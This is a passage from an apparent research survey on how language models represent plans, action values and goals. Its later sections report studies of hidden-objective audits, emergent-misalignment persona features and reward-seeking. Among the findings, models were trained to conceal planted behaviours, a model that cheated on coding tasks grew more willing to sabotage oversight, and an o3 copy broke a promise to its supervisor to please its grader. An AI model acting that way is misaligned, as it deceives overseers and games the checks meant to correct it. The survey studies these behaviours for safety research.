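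Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models are late to learn planning because it is hard to learn and simpler skills improve their predictions first. In pretraining, a model also predicts each word from the correct earlier words, even if it would have chosen worse ones itself. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Conflicting results

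Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at the end of the first line, using the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line set up its final word. They deleted the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model supply a new final word without steering. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and they did so nearly as often for lines written under steering as for ordinary lines. In a question-answering task, steering even the smallest models towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye" changed how often they wrote "a"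 or "an".

Maar and colleagues disagree with Hanna and Ameisen partly because the two papers define success differently. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the smallest Qwen3 models chose "an" unaided, whereas Maar and colleagues asked whether steering could change how often a model used it. The couplet tests also differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so only the second line's wording could point to the rhyme and even a slight hint would show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering active, which may have masked such a hint. Both results could be right if the models prepare slightly for a rhyme but don't rely on that preparation.

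Steering at the last word of the first line is also ambiguous, because it may change either a plan or the model's information about which word it has to rhyme with. Even a model that attended to that word only at the end of the second line would produce the new rhyme. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it contains no word to rhyme with.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied the line break between the two lines of a rhyming couplet, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of lines. It had almost no effect in the other models, which continued to rely on the last word of the first line. Most of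 the larger models therefore represent the rhyme at the line break but don't use that representation to produce it.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters failed a test that the much smaller Gemma passed, which complicates the link with size. The Gemma figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, but Ma and Rui traced about 90% of the effect to five attention heads. They measured only the final rhyme, so the line break might just pass on the sound to match, without any word chosen in advance shaping the line.

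Smaller models give clearer negative results. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme. The same model did show signs of planning in some programming tasks. When it had to sort pairs by their second element, a feature for a "1" that comes later in the code helped it choose a comma. With that feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. The later "1" also disappeared, but this adds little evidence of planning, because closing the bracket left no place for the "1".

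Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to repeat the line-break experiment from Claude on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's feature at the line break strongly affected the new line, but not its rhyme. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. Jacopin also replaced all of this model's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference that could easily be chance. This second test is stronger because it doesn't depend on finding the right features. In Jacopin's view, the results limit how far the Claude finding extends but don't refute it.

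### Represented, used or compared

| Study | Represents a later item | The item shapes an earlier choice | Compares alternatives by consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | Yes: the third move | Yes: the first move | Not tested |
| Cruz | Yes, though weakly for the seventh move | Yes | Suggestive, from pairs of rival lines |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Yes, even in forgotten puzzles | Yes, but later layers can override it | Not shown |
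| Lindsey and colleagues | Yes, in about half of the poems | Yes, in the cases tested | Not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Yes | Yes for "an", but little in couplets | Not tested |
| Maar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Ma and Rui | Yes, in larger models | Tested only for the rhyme itself | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Yes, in some code | Yes, in some code, but not in the couplet | Not tested |
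| Jacopin | No planned rhyme found at the line break | No | Not tested |

To test directly whether a model compares options, researchers could change the predicted result of one option without changing the option itself. In the knight puzzle, they could look for activations that represent whether the rook's arrival on h4 is checkmate, and edit those without altering the representation of the move. If Leela compares lines of play by their results, it should switch to a rival first move. In a couplet, they could choose a first line that offers two rhymes, then change the title so that only one of them could end a sensible second line. A model that compares the possible endings should drop the other rhyme at the line break.

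## Language-model agents that represent the better action and choose the worse

A language-model agent acts by writing out its actions. At every step it has to choose between several options, some of which pay off only much later. When it chooses badly, its activations may contain a poor ranking of the options, or a good ranking that has too little influence on the choice. Researchers can try to tell which by reading the options' values from the activations and comparing them with the agent's choices.

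### A rough map of the grid

To rank moves, an agent needs some information about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model moved through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Its prompt showed the whole grid as text, and it reasoned briefly before choosing up, down, left or right.

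The researchers trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt to identify the contents of each grid square. A small neural network probe was right for about 70% of squares overall. On 11-by-11 grids it was right for 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but they also marked several neighbouring squares and missed many walls.

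This blur might explain some of the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures come from an inaccurate map instead of a lack of goal-directedness. However, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size, so the model evidently had information that the probe did not recover. And because the agent has only four moves to choose from, some mistakes would look right even on an unrelated map.

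Other probes estimated the number of steps to the goal with an average error of about three. That is a crude estimate of the current square's value, but it doesn't rank the available moves.

The researchers then swapped in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Swapping a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. Swapping every layer at once did change it, either at the text of the grid or just before the action. But swapping every layer at the grid text amounts to showing the model the other grid, and doing so just before the action amounts to copying the answer from that grid, so neither result helps locate the map.

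One result hints at a value circuit. When Arghal and colleagues removed a locked door but left its key on the grid, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but they tested this only through the model's behaviour.

### Recognising valid actions

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to write complete plans for two kinds of puzzle, stacking blocks and delivering packages by plane. About 99% of its plans for new puzzles of the same size were valid and reached the goal.

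To find out what the model had learned about the rules, the researchers stopped each plan at a random step and added each possible next action, valid or invalid. Linear probes on the activations for the added action separated valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly. Probes for individual facts did less well. They could detect whether the robot arm was empty, but not reliably whether one particular block was on another.

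The model's output probabilities separated the actions much less well, and the result depended on the training plans:

| Training plans | Puzzles where every valid action was more probable than every invalid one |
|---|---|
| Random valid actions | about 81% |
| Random valid actions that never return to an earlier state | about 29% |
| Optimal plans | about 9% |

The model's training on optimal plans offers a more ordinary explanation for its apparent failure to use knowledge in the last row. Such training does not teach a model to favour a valid action that leads away from the goal. The model gave nearly all the probability to one action, and the order of the rest did not affect its plan.

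Larger puzzles are a better example of a gap. With 6 to 10 blocks instead of 3 to 5, the models trained on random actions never reached the goal, although probes could still identify valid actions. But a model can represent which actions are allowed without representing which are useful, and Emami and colleagues did not test whether the model relies on the information their probes read.

### Signals of surprise and expected success

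Language models also contain signals that resemble the quantities used in reinforcement learning. One is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than expected:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Suppose the corridor agent estimates a total reward of 5 for moving right from B. It moves, loses 1 and reaches C, which it values at 9. With no discounting, the error is −1 + 9 − 5 = 3, so the agent should raise its estimate for that move.

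Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this signal in Meta's Llama 3 70B. The model played 30 short episodes, with its earlier choices and rewards in the prompt. Each episode had two choices between left and right, and only the second earned points. The model often learned the best route. Using a sparse autoencoder, the team found a feature whose strength correlated at 0.58 with the error calculated by a standard learning algorithm.

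Setting this one feature to zero made the model play worse and fit the learning algorithm less well. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation did not worsen the fit, though that is a weak control if the feature was rarely active. Reversing and amplifying the first feature also made later layers track action values less closely. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses a signal of this kind to learn from rewards in its prompt.

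Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, probed a model's activations for its chance of answering a question correctly. Less than 1% of a layer's activations predicted this about as well as the whole layer. Zeroing that 1% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random activations had little effect. They call the evidence preliminary, partly because their selection may overlap with unusually large activations, and removing those could harm the model for other reasons.

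These signals concern how well things are going. To choose between actions, an agent would need to rate each option before trying it.

### The value of a move and of a click

Luo and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B represent such ratings. They took all their readings from the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning or action.

In the first task, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid. It can see only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The list matters because GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for known dead ends when Arghal and colleagues hid parts of their grids and left it to use the history.

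Luo and colleagues define the value of move a in state s as the negative of the remaining distance:

$$V(s,a) = -d_{M(s)}(s_a, g)$$

Here s_a is the square the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route on the known map M, with unseen squares treated as free. In one of their examples, the agent is at [1,1], the goal is at [1,4], and the agent has just discovered an obstacle at [1,2]. The definition gives these values:

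| Move | Next square | Distance ignoring obstacles | Shortest known route | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | [1,2] | 2 | blocked | none |
| Right | [2,1] | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Left | [0,1] | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Down | [1,0] | 4 | 6 | −6 |

A rule that ignored obstacles would select "up" and give "down" the same rating as "left" or "right". The model went right in this example, but agents in the experiment often moved back and forth between two squares. Qwen 7B did so in 81.2% of its runs and reached the goal in 12.6%.

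The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The agent receives an instruction, such as to find a certain kind of media player for under $340, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches. There is no map from which to calculate a click's value. The researchers therefore let the model continue shopping 40 times after each candidate click and averaged the final rewards:

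$$\hat{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{c=1}^{40} R^{(c)}(s,a)$$

This value depends on what the model does later. Clicking on the perfect product has little value if the model keeps browsing and never buys it. The researchers considered only product clicks on pages where the model chose at least two different products across repeated samples.

For the grid, a linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the last token of the prompt. For WebShop, a linear classifier compared the activations for two product codes and predicted which click had the higher value.

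### How often the policy ignores the better option

Luo and colleagues then checked whether the probe and the model's preferred action were right in the same states:

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the policy right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
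| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

This mismatch is called value-policy dissociation. In the grid, the probe was right in at least about 98% of states, which left few states where the policy could be right and the probe wrong. The large imbalance between this case and its reverse therefore adds little to the findings that the best move is easy to read from the activations and that the models often choose another.

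In WebShop, the policy agreed with the probe in only 48% to 51% of cases, about the rate expected by chance, partly because the researchers selected pages where the model's choice varied. Still, the activations contained a signal that was right at least 80% of the time, and the model's choices show no sign of following it.

All three models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, and the two Qwen models have no separate reasoning mode. Similar gaps may be smaller in models that can reason before choosing.

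### Natural Value Transport

If a model represents the right ranking without using it, strengthening that ranking in a form that later layers respond to should improve its choices. Adding the probe's own direction had little effect. Luo and colleagues therefore used Natural Value Transport (NVT), which learns how activations normally change when values change. It fits a matrix B by regression:

$$B = \arg\min_{B} \sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2$$

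Each training example i compares two cases that differ by Δv in value and Δh in activations. The example has weight w, and λ sets the penalty on large entries in B. To change the values by δv, the researchers add αBδv to the activations, where α is a chosen strength.

In the grid, the two cases are prompts that differ only in whether one square is free or blocked, and Δv comes from the probe's readings of the four distances. In WebShop, they are two products on the same page, and Δv is the difference between their average rewards over the 40 continuations. There, Δv is a single number, and the regression has a simple solution:

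$$B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta v_i\,\Delta h_i}{\sum_i w_i\,(\Delta v_i)^2 + \lambda}$$

This is a weighted average of the activation changes that accompany a change in value. Adding it can therefore change a copy of the value that the policy uses but the probe doesn't, as adding (1, 1) does in the two-coordinate example.

The researchers compared NVT with four other edits:

- The probe direction, scaled to produce the intended change in the readout.
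- The probe direction, scaled to the same size as the NVT edit.
- A shuffled version of NVT. In the grid, they matched value changes with the wrong activation changes before fitting B. In WebShop, they scrambled the coordinates of the finished edit.
- A random direction of the same size.

They measured how fast the model's preference for the better-rated action rose as they increased α. The first edit had little effect, and the second worked only at some layers, with no consistent pattern across tasks. NVT was more consistent, especially in later layers. The shuffled and random edits did not reproduce its pattern, so the size of the edit can't explain the result. The grid's shuffled version is the more informative control because it still uses changes that real prompts produce and breaks only their link with value.

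These controls don't show that NVT changes only value. Marking a square as blocked also changes the model's map and probably its next move. An edit learned from late layers might therefore simply make the model answer "right" instead of "up", steering the agent without using any stored value. Luo and colleagues note that changing the prompt may alter more than value information. Checking whether the edit leaves the decoded map intact would help distinguish these possibilities.

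Natural differences between activations don't always steer well either. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the difference between class averages separated the cases best, but adding it raised the main behavioural score only from 0.132 to 0.156. Adding an average of four probe directions raised it to 0.530. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report that the average difference between questions about real and invented things separated the two kinds of question perfectly in a small Gemma model, yet adding it made the model invent more answers. NVT's success in Luo and colleagues' tasks therefore might not carry over to other tasks.

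### Better decisions with a sensor and a push

Luo and colleagues next used both tools while the agents worked. The probe picked the action with the higher predicted value, and NVT pushed the model towards it.

| Task and model | Without steering | With steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid success, Qwen 7B | 0.140 | 0.300 | 24.2% |
| Grid success, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.580 | 0.640 | 16.9% |
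| Grid success, Qwen 32B | 0.590 | 0.680 | 37.3% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen 7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop reward, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen 32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

All six results improved, though some gains are small. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on six more of the 100 grid maps. Steering also reduced the share of Qwen 7B's grid runs that contained a loop from 85% to 64%.

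The steered Qwen 7B still failed on 70% of maps, even though the probe nearly always identified the best move. An agent that followed the probe would probably have done much better, but the researchers wanted to influence the model's own choice instead of replacing it. However, when an agent proposed a move into a known obstacle or off the grid, they substituted the highest-scored valid move. Unless the unsteered agents had the same help, some of the grid improvement may come from these substitutions.

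The gains show that the probe's ranking is useful and that NVT can act on it. They are weaker evidence that the model had computed the ranking itself. If an ordinary route-finding program had chosen the direction of each push in the grid, the agent would presumably have improved just as much.

### Did the model calculate the values?

The grid prompt lists the known map, and linear probes recovered 96% to 98% of the map's squares from the activations. The value probe itself might therefore be computing part of the value from the map.

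A linear probe can't do much of the route calculation itself, because whether an obstacle lengthens a route depends jointly on where the obstacle, the agent and the goal are. Luo and colleagues tested a linear probe on squares where a known obstacle forces a detour, and it predicted the distance to the goal much better than a rule that ignores obstacles.

The missing control is a linear probe trained on the raw map, position and goal, like the board baseline in the Sokoban experiments. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, ran this kind of control in games with hidden information. A linear predictor given the facts in the prompt estimated how often an opponent chose each action almost as well as their probe did, since this takes little more than counting. For two quantities that require nonlinear calculation, the predictor stayed near chance while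 the probe did better, so the model had done some of that calculation itself.

Sobotka and colleagues also found that models could have improved their payoffs in about 95% of games by playing optimally on the beliefs the researchers decoded. But the models didn't consistently earn more when the researchers wrote those beliefs into the prompt. Stating information plainly may not help a model that is poor at working out what to do with it.

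### Whose values?

Another objection is that the researchers chose what counts as the better action. The grid values treat unseen squares as free, whereas the prompt reads "UNKNOWN does not mean free and does not mean obstacle." A cautious agent might sensibly prefer a longer route through squares it has seen, and the comparison would count this as a mistake. But caution doesn't explain why agents pace between two squares, and agents pushed towards the researchers' preferred moves reached the goal more often.

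In WebShop, the problem is instead noise in the value estimates. If final rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages of 40 continuations has a standard error of about 0.11. When two products have similar values, the worse one could easily be labeled as better. Luo and colleagues test only the order of the options, which makes their results less dependent on exact values, but noise can reverse the order too.

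Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, avoid choosing the values by inferring them from the agent's behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. The researchers fitted a value function g that made the model's own moves as probable as possible, and used probes to estimate which state the model represented itself as being in. They then calculated how much expected value each move gave up:

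$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[g(s_{a'})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(s_a)\big]$$

The averages cover the states that were possible according to the probes. R is zero if the model makes the best move according to its own estimated beliefs and values. R averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The model's position was harder to decode after reasoning, so a clearer representation of the grid doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

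The values fitted by this method predicted only 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the fitted values are wrong, a move that appears to contradict the agent's preferences may only contradict the researchers' estimate of them. Asking the model about its surroundings was more direct. In three cases, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked, although it had chosen to move that way.

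Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice during its reasoning. Adding a steering direction to the activations produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, the same as a random direction. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that said its second choice was correct worked far better. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

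## Objectives and personas that switch with context in language models

Researchers need to know an agent's values to compare them with its choices. The grid and shopping studies had to choose those values or infer them from behaviour. Another approach is to train a model to have a particular objective and then see whether an investigation can find it, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They used synthetic documents (invented articles and memos that treat a claim as true) to give a language model beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The trained model behaved in line with these beliefs, according to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

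A simple habit, such as ending every answer with a compliment, wouldn't depend on such beliefs. Something in this model must connect the belief that reward models favour a behaviour to the behaviour itself, and that connection is a candidate for a value circuit. But the finding is behavioural, so it doesn't show where the connection is or whether it is one circuit or many.

### Searching for planted behaviours

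Marks and colleagues also used two techniques that exploit how a model's behavior changes with its role. One has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other removes the chat format, so the model only continues text. Both may bring out information the model has learned to withhold when it speaks as an assistant.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested these and other tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a geopolitical loyalty. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways (example conversations or synthetic documents) and used two methods to train the models not to confess it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

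| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model, possibly because the tool collected features from 50 general prompts. It might have missed, for example, a feature that activates only when the conversation turns to AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes underused its tools, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis.

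Tools that read or edit activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% where the researchers had used synthetic documents and the weaker of the two methods against confession. But a correct guess wouldn't reveal a goal, because the agent only had to identify a behaviour such as flattery. A model might flatter people out of habit or because it favours outcomes in which they are pleased.

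### How researchers find a persona feature

Sparse autoencoders have worked better on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for quick ways to make money. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change behind this. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each of bad code or bad advice, and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the copies with the original:

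1. They ran the models on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They took 1,000 promising features and added each one's direction to the original model's activations.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then subtracted these directions in the misaligned copies, which made those copies less malicious.

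The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds strongly to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by having it play a character. Adding this feature makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. In their main comparison, the increase in the feature's activation distinguished every misaligned copy from every aligned one.

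One proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice strengthens such a character because this makes the bad advice more probable, but the character's other behaviour comes with it. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on a reasoning model, although it supplies only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models.

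Later work supports the idea that the personas come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with a single feature and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Wang and colleagues chose features that rose in misaligned models, but such features might be a by-product of the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing their effects with those of random directions.

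Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. An auditor may lack these advantages, which probably explains much of the difference between their results and those in *AuditBench*.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's method for finding persona vectors starts from a description of a trait instead of a dictionary of features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic procedure produces two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without, and that the vector is the difference between their averages. Adding the vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait and subtracting it suppresses the trait, which can counteract an unwanted change from fine-tuning. Developers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations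 point along the vector. Other researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and showed that they could combine traits by arithmetic on the vectors.

Like other steering vectors made this way, a persona vector contains everything that differs between the two groups, which may include tone and vocabulary as well as the trait.

### How little data it takes

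Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples to see how much bad data a model needed before its persona changed. They kept the total at 6,000 examples:

| Share of bad examples | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% bad code or health advice | Toxic persona feature clearly more active, but no malicious answers in the tests |
| 25% bad health advice | Mild misalignment |
| 75% insecure code | Mild misalignment |

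The feature can therefore give an early warning. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

The change is easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, a copy that had learned to write insecure code gave malicious answers only 0.1% of the time. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but left the copy more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. The broad persona and the narrow coding habit thus seem partly separable.

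### Playing a role or ranking outcomes

A persona feature resembles a shard because it influences decisions and depends on context. It might influence decisions by setting a role, so that a villain feature makes the model write what a villain would probably write, or by ranking outcomes, so that the same feature makes the model favour whichever option it predicts will cause harm.

Suppose a model must press one of two buttons, and according to its instructions the red one deletes a hospital's records and the blue one backs them up. If a feature makes the model favour harm, swapping the descriptions should make the model switch buttons. A feature that only sets a tone might produce gloating text whichever button the model presses. However, a model that imitates a villain well enough would also switch. A switch would therefore show that the feature affects how the model ranks outcomes, but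 not that this is its only effect.

The 44 prompts in the GPT-4o study mostly ask for advice or opinions, so they don't provide this test. One result gives some support to the first explanation. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire could increase factual errors. A general preference for harm should presumably have made the advice less accurate too, because wrong advice can hurt people. The features look more like different characters with different habits, although Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how these features drive behaviour.

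### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues come closer to testing how a model ranks outcomes. They asked whether reinforcement learning makes models seek the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. A model that seeks its grader's approval will behave the same as one that follows its developers' intentions if the grader and developers agree, so the researchers created cases where they disagree.

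They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one set, the grader prefers some feature f of the answers and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The second set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how an AI model behaves, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If R is how often a copy's answers have the feature, the measure is

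$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{logit}\, R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where the logit is the log odds used in the chess experiments. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Stating opposite preferences for the two parties is necessary because a model may otherwise apply a belief about one to the other. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

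The researchers applied the method to saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then has to break the promise to finish its work. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The last column converts the rates to log odds:

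| Copy of o3 | Promise broken: grader rewards finishing | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late copy broke its promise before it had read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

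The trend also appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the late copy followed the grader more than the early copy did, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little, so a general improvement in absorbing documents probably doesn't explain the trend.

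As in the corridor example, the researchers edited a belief and used the resulting choice to identify a motive. The late copy did opposite things under the two sets of documents, each time moving towards what it believed the grader would reward. This is better evidence of a preference over outcomes than a change of tone would be. It doesn't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, because the definition of reward-seeking covers both.

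It also doesn't show where the preference is located in the model. The nearest internal evidence comes from Anthropic's report on its Claude Fable 5 model, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. Probes showed that the model represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from those that weren't, and the distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. So the model used that representation, but the edit might have removed a belief that a grader was present rather than a desire to please it. The evidence about channel 55 in the maze agent is ambiguous in the same way.

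The behavioural result also calls for caution. The o3 trend comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. For a course project, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to get the method to work.

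### Several drives or one that works everywhere

Shard theory predicts several goals tied to different contexts, while Ruthenis expects a capable agent to compile its goals into one. Recent work on language models treats whether an agent has one goal or several as a question about selection. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing a model by the computations that influence its actions. Each may activate only in certain contexts, and training makes some more influential and others less so.

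The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast this happens under GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times and strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. If a fraction π of the answers show some behaviour, and their average advantage is Ā, then each batch adds this much to the behaviour's log-weight:

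$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

Here κη is a constant of the training set-up. Suppose the behaviour scores g standard deviations above the alternatives. Its average advantage is (1 − π)g and theirs is −πg, so the log odds of the behaviour rise by 2κηgπ(1 − π) per batch. For the same g, a behaviour found in half the answers therefore gains about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. This is why the report predicts the results of training from how common a behaviour was beforehand and how much the reward favours it.

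*Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of GRPO in which, among equally good strategies, the one with the highest initial probability eventually takes over completely. But this describes competition in one setting. A different strategy could win in each environment, which would leave a language model with many drives, each tied to a particular context.

What happens across environments depends on how far learning transfers. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, models a choice between reasoning about reward and using skills specific to each environment. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why variety matters. Suppose each training session adds 4 points to a local skill, which helps only in that environment, and 1 point to a general strategy, which helps everywhere. With 120 sessions divided equally:

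| Environments | Each local skill | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 |
| 12 | 40 | 120 |

For the same total amount of training, the local skills win when there are two environments and lose when there are twelve. In the post's simulations, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start, but only if it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

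Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. These measurements are meant to give researchers a common way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. The argument that variety favours general strategies could be tested this way.

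However, a strategy that works everywhere needn't be reward-seeking. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well. Reasoning about the grader may also be useless without the local skill. A model that can predict that its grader will reward working code still has to write the code, so training on coding might help it more. The post assumes that practising one kind of skill doesn't improve the other, which it acknowledges is probably unrealistic.

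The o3 results fit neither extreme neatly. Sensitivity to the grader rose on average across the 14 tasks, as we would expect from a general drive. But the increase was large in short Python problems and the broken-promise task, and smaller and less certain in longer programming exercises and coding tasks with a moral dilemma. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation. A model might think about its grader in tasks that resemble its training and rely on other habits in ordinary conversation.

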